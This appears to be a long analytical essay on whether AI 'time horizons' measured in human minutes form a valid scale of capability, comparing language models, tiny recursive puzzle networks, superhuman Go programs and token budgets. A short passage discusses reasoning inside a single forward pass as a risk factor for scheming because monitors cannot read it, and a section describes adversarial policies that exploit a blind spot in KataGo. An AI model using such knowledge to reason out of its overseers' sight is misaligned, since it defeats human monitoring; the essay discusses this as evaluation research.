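An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone testing three baths by hand can rank them as cool, warm and hot, but can't tell whether the cool and warm baths are as far apart in temperature as the warm and hot ones.

On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing at every point. In Celsius, for example, going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 70 to 80. But water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two.

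A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice the temperature of 100 kelvin.

Minutes form a ratio scale, but capability measured in minutes may not. In his August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis gives the example of someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres. They are about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but that doesn't make them half as good at football, although speed helps. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warns more generally that the slopes and bends in charts of AI progress have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units. Minutes are a natural unit of human work, but may not be one of machine ability.

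### Lewis's argument about minutes

Lewis starts by observing that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks it completes. The horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points. Growth that looks exponential in minutes therefore looks steady in percentages, apart from a faster stretch since 2024.

This doesn't make percentages the better unit. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If METR had spread the tasks evenly across those doublings, each would contain about 6% of them. The straight line partly reflects how METR spread its tasks. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that percentages also stop at 100, which is why METR wanted another measure.

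Lewis then suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. With a suitable choice of units, his idea is:

human time = constant × 2^(difficulty − the person's ability)

The time a task takes doubles with each extra unit of difficulty and halves with each extra unit of ability. Lewis cites research on mental tests, where completion times fit this pattern, and METR's finding that maintainers were many times faster than contractors on the same code. He doubts that anyone would call the maintainers many times more capable.

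If this is right, exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady gains. Suppose a constant of one minute, a person of ability zero, and an AI system that masters one more unit of difficulty every six months. Its horizon goes from 32 minutes to 64 and then to 128. The horizon grows exponentially because people's working time doubles with each unit of difficulty, even though the system improves at a constant rate.

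Lewis uses a single version change to show the problem with counting gains in minutes. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes (corrected from 320 in March 2026 because of a statistical mistake) and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the new version would have added 426 minutes of capability, more than the 293 gained in the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the same change is about 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

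Lewis admits that this may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was very uncertain. Measured by the 80% horizon, the change was only 40% as large as all the earlier change combined. But any quantity that keeps doubling produces such comparisons. In minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

His argument makes it hard to treat minutes as units of capability, but it doesn't prove that the logarithm is the correct scale. Nobody has an independent way to measure difficulty. If researchers define a unit of difficulty as whatever doubles the time, time grows exponentially with difficulty by definition. Lewis accepts that the math works on either scale and that the choice is partly a matter of taste. The choice also doesn't affect some forecasts. Someone who extends METR's trend to a horizon of 167 hours gets the same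 date whether they describe the trend as exponential growth in minutes or steady growth in doublings.

### Whether doublings are equal

Lewis's objection to minutes, if anything, supports the third premise. If each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, then doublings are the equal steps that METR needs.

Nguyen and Fithian define "equal" more precisely. In their statistical model, a given gain in ability multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task, much as a gain in Elo does against every opponent. The model puts ability on an interval scale, which has no true zero. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so in this model it is meaningless to say that one system has twice the ability of another.

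METR's published horizons match these abilities almost perfectly, so the steps on METR's chart are nearly equal if we read it as a scale of ability labeled in minutes. The steps are unequal if we read them as human time, because the conversion curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even the ability scale depends on assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian use a logistic curve, but a curve of another shape could fit similar data and space the systems differently. Lewis notes that chess ratings once used a different curve, which predicted too few wins by weaker players. More basically, the odds of completing METR's tasks may not rise in step with the ability those tasks are supposed to represent. A reader of Lewis's essay replied that even temperature has no single correct scale for every purpose. For someone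 cooling a quantum computer, one degree is far harder to remove near absolute zero than at room temperature.

### The join between short and long tasks

Unequal steps could also make progress appear to change speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up around 2024 on three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. A separate trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fit the data best. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Epoch links their faster improvement to reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics.

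Lewis proposes that at least part of the acceleration could come from the tests. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are nearly all from SWAA, its collection of single small actions, and most of the rest are from HCAST. Scores began to rise faster around the time models had mastered the shortest quarter.

A small improvement on single actions can produce a large improvement on long tasks. Suppose a model gets 97% of single actions right and its successor gets 98%. On one-action tasks, the success rate rises by one point. On a task of 50 actions that must all go right, it rises from 22% to 36%. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore gain slowly on the short SWAA tasks and quickly on the longer HCAST tasks, and its measured horizon would grow faster as it moved from SWAA to HCAST.

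An oddity in METR's calculation supports him: a model can get a lower horizon by doing better on short tasks. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. This happens because METR fits a single slope to both collections, and a perfect record on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% earlier.

Lewis doesn't consider the case conclusive, and the acceleration could be both real and exaggerated. If he is right, any family of models should improve faster once it reaches the longer tasks, whenever that happens. If Epoch is right, progress should speed up when training changes, whatever level the models have reached. A new architecture could help tell the two explanations apart if it started low enough to pass the join. If it started above the join, its rate of progress would not be comparable with that of language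 models before 2024.

### Whether minutes suit economic questions

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes might still be the right unit for economic questions. A system that can do tasks twice as long would then be twice as useful, even if it isn't twice as intelligent.

Lewis thinks this helps only a little. An eight-hour task from METR's collection isn't a day's work in a real job, and he compares the relation between the horizon and economic value to the relation between a footballer's sprint times and his transfer fee. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, the results of METR's studies of programmers using AI ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. He prefers to measure economic value in money, for instance by what customers will pay for an upgraded model.

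Better-paid tasks are also not always harder for a model. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming tasks and a model's success on them. Kwa doesn't know why, since price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. He also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

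The value of a longer horizon depends as well on how much work comes in tasks of that length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, assumes that AI automates every task shorter than its horizon. Above a certain length, the share of work left to people is:

share left = starting share × (horizon ÷ starting horizon)^(−k)

Here k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. If k is 1 and people still do 40% of the work, successive doublings reduce their share to 20%, 10% and 5%. The first doubling automates 20 percentage points of the work, and the third only 5. In this model, equal increases in minutes do not automate equal amounts of work, and neither do equal numbers of doublings.

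### No finite horizon at human level

The time scale has a different problem when a system becomes as reliable on long tasks as on short ones. If its success rate never falls to 50% as tasks get longer, it has no finite time horizon.

The readings become extreme well before that. The table shows three hypothetical systems that each succeed on 88% of one-minute tasks. The other figures come from METR's formula. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

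| Slope b | Success on a 40-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 17 hours |
| 0.1 | 71% | 9 working years |
| 0.05 | 81% | 9 million working years |

The last two systems differ by ten percentage points on a week's work, but their horizons differ by a factor of a million. A modest change in reliability or a small measurement error could produce such a gap.

Something similar has happened with real data. The measure in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which compares a model's reliability with people's, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks.

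An AI system that matches people can still have a finite horizon on METR's scale, because people fail too. A system with the same success rates as the people METR timed would have the same horizon as them, about 1.5 hours. Daniel Filan gives a more extreme case in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If only one person in 10,000 can do certain one-hour tasks and an AI system completes 30% of them, the system's 50% horizon on METR's scale is still below one hour. His guest, the forecaster Eli Lifland, prefers to assume that the person always finishes eventually. A system at least as good as such a person at every task length would have no finite horizon, and neither would a better one, so the scale could not distinguish them.

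### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, base their forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) on the argument that AI systems will eventually outperform people at every task length, so the time-horizon trend "should eventually shoot to infinity". A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if such systems will arrive at a definite date, the doublings must get faster. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument in an appendix to METR's paper, though they add that an infinite horizon would not mean an arbitrarily capable AI.

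The AI Futures model represents this by making each doubling easier than the previous one by a constant factor, d. It counts the effort in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms and data. If effective compute multiplies at a steady rate, the same factor applies to calendar time, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is the length of the first divided by (1 − d). With a first doubling of six months:

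| Each doubling takes | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 85% as long as the last | 3 years 4 months |
| 92% as long | 6 years 3 months |
| 99% as long | 50 years |
| Just as long | Never |

The full model is similarly sensitive to d. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045, according to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*. Kwa, who thinks the argument for an infinite horizon is good, notes that d can move the forecast for the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to settle its value.

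Lifland gives 90% weight to faster-than-exponential growth. Besides the argument from infinity, he relies on the intuition that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many different skills, while a system that can manage a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills it needs for a 500-year one. He chose d largely by judging the relative difficulty of such steps, with a little weight on past data. When Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland said that relying on intuition was unavoidable for now.

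His intuition contradicts the third premise. If going from 100 to 500 years is an easier step than going from one to five minutes, then equal multiples of human time are not equal gains, and the conversion curve must flatten for very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian think the curve could be unusually steep or unusually flat beyond METR's current tasks.

### Objections to the infinite horizon

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* replies that the argument partly assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon and steady doubling can't produce one, perhaps the current course of AI development doesn't lead to superintelligence. A superintelligent system might also have a finite horizon of thousands or millions of years.

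The essay also questions the intuition about skills. Employers can use a week's trial to choose someone for a job lasting years, because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, so success on short tasks is a weaker sign of success on long ones for AI than for people.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes two reasons why long tasks might be hard for a machine. They may require ideas it can't find, an obstacle that greater intelligence could remove completely. Or they may have many steps, any of which can go fatally wrong. In the second case, any constant risk of an unrecoverable error keeps the horizon finite. With Ord's half-life formula, a risk of one in a million per hour gives a horizon of about 350 working years. No practical test could distinguish that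 from an infinite horizon, but a forecaster would have no reason to expect the doublings to speed up without limit.

Lifland expects the success curve to flatten as systems get better at long tasks, but said in the interview that this didn't seem to be happening yet. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all 26 language models the same slope predicted the models' results better than METR's separate slopes on all but one of 12 measures. This fits his observation, since a shared slope would probably predict less well if the newest models had much flatter curves. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nevertheless argues that growth is already faster than exponential on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

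By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project was also forecasting from a different quantity, how much AI speeds up programming (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, and that the extra speed doubled every five months. That would make them three times as fast after five months and five times as fast after ten. These multiples have a direct meaning, but they are hard to measure now that few programmers are willing to work without AI.

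### Rankings and multiples across architectures

A new architecture could have its own conversion curve. Suppose that curve hardly rises between 1 and 10 hours because the system finds all tasks in that range about equally hard. A slight improvement could then raise its horizon from 1 hour to 10, which is more than three doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a language model would need about a year for the same increase. On METR's chart, the new architecture would appear to be advancing much faster than language models, even though its developers had made only a small gain.

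The ranking would still be right. The improved version is better than its predecessor. If it completes half of 10-hour tasks and a language model completes half of 5-hour tasks, it is also ahead of the language model at that level of reliability. We can rank systems as long as the curve rises, but we need to know its shape to compare the sizes of gains.

Even ranking two systems requires specifying a success rate if their slopes differ. For example, a language model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, while a new system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.3 has an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. The new system ranks higher for someone who can accept failure half the time, but lower for someone who needs an 80% success rate. Its 4-hour horizon doesn't make it twice as capable for either of them.

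## When two systems with the same reading have different strengths

A language model and a new kind of system could both have a two-hour horizon yet succeed on quite different tasks. The fourth premise of the argument for independence is that such differences are too small to matter, so one number describes a system well enough. This is roughly true of language models, because they tend to fail on the same tasks, but it is far from true of some systems with other designs or training.

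### The condition for sharing a scale

Two kinds of system can share a time scale if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for both. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model makes it possible to state this more exactly. With one more term, the difficulty of a task for a particular system is:

difficulty = f(human time) + the task's own deviation + a leftover for this system

As before, f is the conversion curve, and the task's own deviation is the same for every system. The leftover allows for tasks that suit one system better than another of equal ability. The condition is that a single f fits both kinds of system and the leftovers are small and unrelated to the kind of system.

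A task that is harder or easier than its duration predicts does little harm if the deviation affects all systems alike. But language models might do well on one-hour software repairs and badly on one-hour photograph searches, while a new system does the reverse. A single curve might still run through the middle of both sets of results, but the deviations from it would depend on the kind of system, and the number of repairs and searches in the suite would determine which system looked better.

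Even among language models, task length leaves some of a model's successes and failures unexplained. If a model's success curve gave the right probability for every task of a given length, all of METR's runs of that model on a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did in 83%. Some of the excess comes from tasks that are unusually easy or hard for every model. But Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for correlation between repeated runs, because ability and difficulty don't fully describe how well a particular model does on a particular task.

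METR guessed in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its time horizon estimates would probably stay within their confidence intervals if its model let a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time humans need, though it had not explored this thoroughly. The guess is plausible for language models, which share many weaknesses with one another. To check it for a new kind of system, evaluators could fit one conversion curve to the results from all systems, then fit a separate curve to each kind, and compare how well each approach predicts results on held-out tasks.

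### The same horizon with different slopes

Suppose that two systems both have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, but one has a slope b of 0.7 and the other a slope of 0.25. METR's formula gives these success rates:

| Human time of the task | Steep curve (b = 0.7) | Flat curve (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 62% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 38% |
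| 32 hours | 6% | 27% |

If both systems were released on the same day, METR's chart would show them as a single dot. An employer with many short jobs would much prefer the steep system, because the flat one fails more than a quarter of 7.5-minute tasks. Someone worried about what AI could do in a week has more reason to worry about the flat system, because it has a 25% chance of completing a 40-hour task, compared with 5% for the steep one.

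Evaluators can fix this problem by publishing only one more number. It could be the slope, because the horizon and the slope together determine the whole curve. A second horizon would also work. For example, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes for the steep system and less than 3 minutes for the flat one.

The fix works only if the real success rates follow a curve of this shape. On its original tasks, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that the model had succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, but on about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. No curve that falls with task length can reproduce this. METR had few long tasks, so the pattern may be partly chance, but it would also appear if the longer tasks suited the model better.

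### A system with no horizon

In a hypothetical suite, half the tasks at every length are symbolic, such as writing a program, and half are perceptual, such as finding a crack in a photograph of a bridge. A system that solves every symbolic task and no perceptual one would succeed on 50% of one-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 40-hour tasks.

This system has no single 50% horizon because every task length fits the definition. In METR's formula, a and b are both zero, so a/b is undefined. Nguyen and Fithian exclude such cases by assuming that a system's success rate always falls as tasks get longer.

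In practice, the fitting program would probably return a number anyway, because no real suite is perfectly balanced. Suppose 55% of the one-minute tasks are symbolic, and this share falls steadily to 45% among the 16-hour tasks. The system's success rate then falls from 55% to 45%, and its horizon comes out at about 31 minutes. This result comes entirely from the evaluators' choice of tasks, because the system does equally well on all symbolic tasks.

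A less extreme specialist has a proper horizon, so its imbalance is easier to miss. Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours on symbolic tasks and 7.5 minutes on perceptual ones, with a slope of 0.7 on both. It succeeds on 89% of one-hour symbolic tasks and 11% of one-hour perceptual tasks, which averages 50%. Its horizon on the mixed suite is therefore one hour, the same as for a generalist with a one-hour horizon on both kinds of task.

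The specialist's overall curve is flatter than the generalist's. The specialist completes 26% of all 8-hour tasks, and the generalist completes 11%. An unusually flat curve can therefore be a sign that a system has very uneven abilities, but a system that is equally unreliable at everything could also produce one. To tell which is the case, evaluators have to look at the symbolic and perceptual tasks separately.

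### One model with two horizons

The same trained network can have two very different horizons depending on how evaluators make it answer. A language model normally writes out its reasoning before answering and can use what it has written. In a single forward pass, the input goes through the network's layers once and the model has to answer immediately, somewhat like a person who must answer a sum without working it out on paper.

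Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), made models answer easy mathematics problems without written reasoning and then applied METR's method. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons measured this way had been doubling every 9 months. When the same model worked with written reasoning and tools, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than 80 times as long.

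The factor of 80 doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because METR used software tasks and Greenblatt used mathematics problems whose human times the model itself had estimated. But a gap this large would be hard to explain by the choice of tasks or errors in the estimates alone.

The 3.5 minutes is also close to the 4-minute horizon that METR's data give for GPT-4 on software tasks, but the two systems have different abilities. GPT-4 could open files, run a program and react to an error message, while Opus 4.5 in a single pass can only state an answer. The two numbers come from different tasks and different ways of working, which can't be seen from either number alone.

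Human time let Greenblatt track an unusual ability on a single scale across several generations of models, but it doesn't show why the models fail. A single pass through a model uses a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another, whereas a person can keep adding steps. Many recent models do substantially better at these problems if unrelated filler text comes before the answer, which seems to give them room for more calculation. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from it. Filler text would hardly help a person, so human time is unlikely to predict which problems the filler makes easier for models.

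Greenblatt measured single-pass ability because it bears on safety. People who monitor an AI system can read its written reasoning, but they can't easily see what it works out inside the network. The ability to reason without writing it down is a major risk factor for scheming, in which a system secretly works against its developers. For judging that risk, the single-pass figure of 3.5 minutes matters more than the 4 hours 49 minutes.

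### Small networks that solve puzzles

In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters. It fills in a whole grid, feeds the result back into itself and revises it, up to 16 times, whereas a language model writes its answer one piece at a time. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM with a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek R1.

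As well as solving ARC puzzles, these networks do well on very hard Sudokus and on finding the shortest path through large mazes. The table compares TRM with OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model from early 2025, using the scores Jolicoeur-Martineau reports.

| Test | TRM | o3-mini (high reasoning setting) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 74.7% | 0% |
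| Maze-Hard | 85.3% | 0% |

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take people about 30 seconds and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles about 300, so the first two rows are enough to estimate a rough time horizon for each system. METR's formula gives 24 seconds for TRM and 18 seconds for o3-mini, with slopes of about 0.7 and 0.85. These figures are only illustrative, because two points always fit a curve exactly and the two systems faced partly different sets of puzzles. Still, both systems did worse on the test that takes people longer, and their horizons are close. Based on the ARC results alone, TRM might look like a slightly better version of o3-mini.

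Outside ARC, the two systems perform differently. TRM solves most of the Sudokus and mazes, and o3-mini solves none. But o3-mini can write a program, summarise a contract or translate a letter, while TRM can only fill in grids of the kind it has trained on. TRM couldn't attempt METR's tasks because it can't read the instructions. Its horizon on ARC puzzles doesn't help predict how it would do on other tasks.

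The ARC score also means something different for these networks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, less than the 41% its makers had reported on public ones but still impressive for its size. A person looks at a puzzle's examples, works out the rule and applies it. When HRM answers, it receives only the test grid and an identification number for the puzzle, and relies on what it learned from that puzzle's examples during training. It can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data.

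ARC Prize then trained HRM on just the examples from the 400 puzzles in the public test, leaving out the 560 other puzzles its makers had used. The score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM had never seen the answers to the test grids, but most of its success came from studying those particular puzzles rather than from general puzzle-solving skill. A task's human time is the same whether a system works out the new rule in 30 seconds or needs hours of training on that rule beforehand.

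The evidence points mostly to training, rather than architecture, as the cause of HRM's narrow profile. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's special design with a transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of the original. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a hierarchical recurrent network trained to work with language, and reports competitive results with far less computing power and text than usual. If developers built a version that could use tools, evaluators could run it on METR's tasks to see how much a change of architecture matters when the training is closer to a language model's.

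A change of architecture can still make a system better at one task and worse at another, so its measured effect depends on which task the benchmark uses. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's attention mechanism, which lets each cell of the grid draw on information from the others, with a simpler component. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.4% on Sudoku but fell from 85.3% to zero on mazes.

Later networks have improved on TRM without handling a much wider range of tasks. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran several reasoning paths in parallel through a network of this type and chose the answer by vote, which raised its Sudoku score to 96.1%. The network in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reached 98.4% on Sudoku and 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and also learned some arithmetic. In November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) still reported tests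 on Sudokus, mazes, ARC and six kinds of pencil puzzle.

Baek and colleagues conclude that Sudoku-Extreme tests a "fundamentally different axis" from the one on which large language models have improved. The networks and the language models do have different strengths, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because some of the difference comes from how the researchers ran the test. The language models that scored zero date from early 2025, and the paper's table has no Sudoku scores for newer ones such as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1. The networks had also been trained on a thousand Sudokus, each shuffled in a thousand ways. And an agent that can run code, as METR's can, needs only a short program to solve any Sudoku.

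### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A rating can also accurately measure a system's usual strength without revealing a serious weakness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

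Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs. Human experts learned to do it without a computer's help and then consistently beat the programs.

Elo ratings can't represent this. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97% of games is about 600 points stronger than the opponent. The attacker should therefore be about 600 points above KataGo, which is above every professional, but an amateur can beat the attacker. No set of three ratings fits all three results. Wang and colleagues' finding was surprising because earlier research suggested that such circles become rarer as players get stronger.

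KataGo's rating correctly predicts that it will beat a professional who plays ordinary Go. The rating doesn't reflect KataGo's blind spot because it comes from games against opponents who weren't looking for one. A time horizon has the same limitation because it averages over tasks that METR chose to resemble useful work rather than to exploit a particular system's weaknesses.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but once the attacker had trained a little more, it won 92% of the time with a slight variation on its strategy. Another attacker won 91% of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly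 gave away two stones for no reason.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. But a newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against that defender, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The new attacks differed only subtly from the old ones, and a person who had learned to handle one could easily handle the others.

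The third attempted repair changed the architecture. Go programs normally use convolutional networks, which process a board in small overlapping patches, and perhaps this made it hard for them to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained the first program of professional strength that used a transformer instead, but it had the same weakness. They suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that learns only from games against itself rarely encounters a strategy it wouldn't use.

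As with the puzzle networks, a system's profile depended heavily on its training. Two systems can therefore share a hidden weakness despite having different architectures, or have quite different strengths even though their architectures are similar. Evaluators can't predict how far a new system's results will depart from those of language models just from knowing that its architecture is different.

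### Reporting results by domain

The natural defence of human scales is that evaluators can report more than one number for a system. METR already calculates separate horizons for software, driving and questions about videos. The imaginary system that solves every symbolic task and no perceptual one has no horizon on a mixed suite, but separate results for the two kinds of task describe it completely. Two architectures could share a scale in the domains where the condition holds, and evaluators could use another measure elsewhere.

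Evaluators can also publish more of the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian recommend a chart that shows each system's estimated success rate at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The steep and flat systems with the same two-hour horizon would look different on this chart. If human time is a poor guide to difficulty for some systems, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the estimated abilities instead, without converting them into minutes.

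Estimating a separate horizon for each domain would make each estimate less precise. METR's suite of 228 tasks would leave about 23 tasks for each of ten domains. Even with the whole suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon. With so few tasks per domain, many apparent strengths and weaknesses could be due to chance. Evaluators would need far more tasks and would have to time people on them.

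Evaluators also have to know which domains to separate. Before 2022 nobody would have thought to test Go programs separately on ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues found that weakness by training an opponent to search for weaknesses. A profile can reveal only weaknesses that somebody has thought to test for, and a list of human abilities may be a poor place to start for an unfamiliar architecture.

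### Weighting the parts of a profile

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, combines a profile with a single score. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a theory that psychologists developed from tests of human intelligence:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
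- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 still scored zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia.

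The equal weights are a convention, and the choice of weights can determine which system scores higher. Suppose a new system also scores 57%, but has full marks for storing memories and lower marks than GPT-5 elsewhere. If long-term storage counted for 40% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 60% equally, GPT-5 would fall to 38% and the new system would rise to 71%. Someone choosing an assistant for a project lasting several months might reasonably prefer these weights, though they wouldn't suit someone who needs answers to unrelated questions.

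The choice of weights matters less when abilities are correlated, because a system that is best at nearly everything ranks first under almost any weights. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that AI models show a similar pattern across benchmarks. The puzzle networks are an exception. TRM beats o3-mini by 85 points on mazes but can't read a sentence, so the choice of weights determines which ranks higher.

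A single time horizon also depends on weights, although nobody sets them deliberately. Each kind of work counts roughly in proportion to its share of the tasks. METR found its trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition" even when it tested only language models, and the composition matters more when systems have less in common.

Basing a safety rule on an average across domains could be a mistake, even with carefully chosen weights, because a strength in one domain can be dangerous however weak the system is in the others. The system that solves every symbolic task might be able to break into computer networks, but its failures on photographs would halve its average. A rule based on the system's highest horizon in any dangerous domain would catch it, if evaluators had tested it in that domain.

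## Time, money and tools allowed during the test

A language model's horizon can depend heavily on whether it may reason in writing and use tools. Evaluators also decide how long a system may run, how much it may spend and how many times it may try. The fifth premise of the argument for independence is that these decisions don't favour one kind of system over another.

The time horizon leaves out how long the AI works and what the work costs. One system with a two-hour horizon might need ten minutes and $2 for a typical two-hour task, while another might need a week and $5,000. The budget wouldn't affect the measured horizon if extra time and money stopped helping after a certain point. METR relies on this, and gave its models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. But METR (2026) concedes that the time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget, and that this matters when extra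 spending still improves an agent's results at a cost similar to a person's pay.

### Horizons that grow with the budget

Until late 2025, many models soon stopped benefiting as their budget grew, because they lost track of the task or couldn't recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens on cybersecurity tasks.

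The token allowance has a large effect on time horizons. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. Raising the allowance alone therefore lengthened the horizon by nearly three doublings.

A fixed token limit stops the longest tasks first, because they generally need the most tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, and found that tasks taking humans twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested could complete a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

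The token limit also changes the measured speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to AISI's earlier estimate at the lower limit, the doubling time would shrink from 4.7 months to about 2.9. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

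A new architecture might need computation in a different pattern, such as the same large amount of practice for every task, long or short. A tight limit on computation would then make it fail at tasks of all lengths, and evaluators could mistake the effect of the limit for a lack of ability.

### A system that learns by practice

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that uses no language. It takes in the screen as an image, acts by pressing keys, and learns each task from scratch by trial and error, using its score as feedback. It achieves nothing on the first day. After 40 hours it has either mastered the task or made no progress. Call it P, for practice, and call an ordinary language-model agent L. Anyone who wants to put P and L on one chart has to make at least five decisions.

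| Decision | Choice that helps L | Choice that helps P |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A limit on the number of actions | A limit on money, if P's actions are cheap |
| Elapsed time | Eight hours | Several weeks |
| Attempts | Several, each from a blank start | One long attempt |
| Tools | A command line | A fast simulator to practise in |
| Interface | Written instructions | A picture of the screen and a running score |

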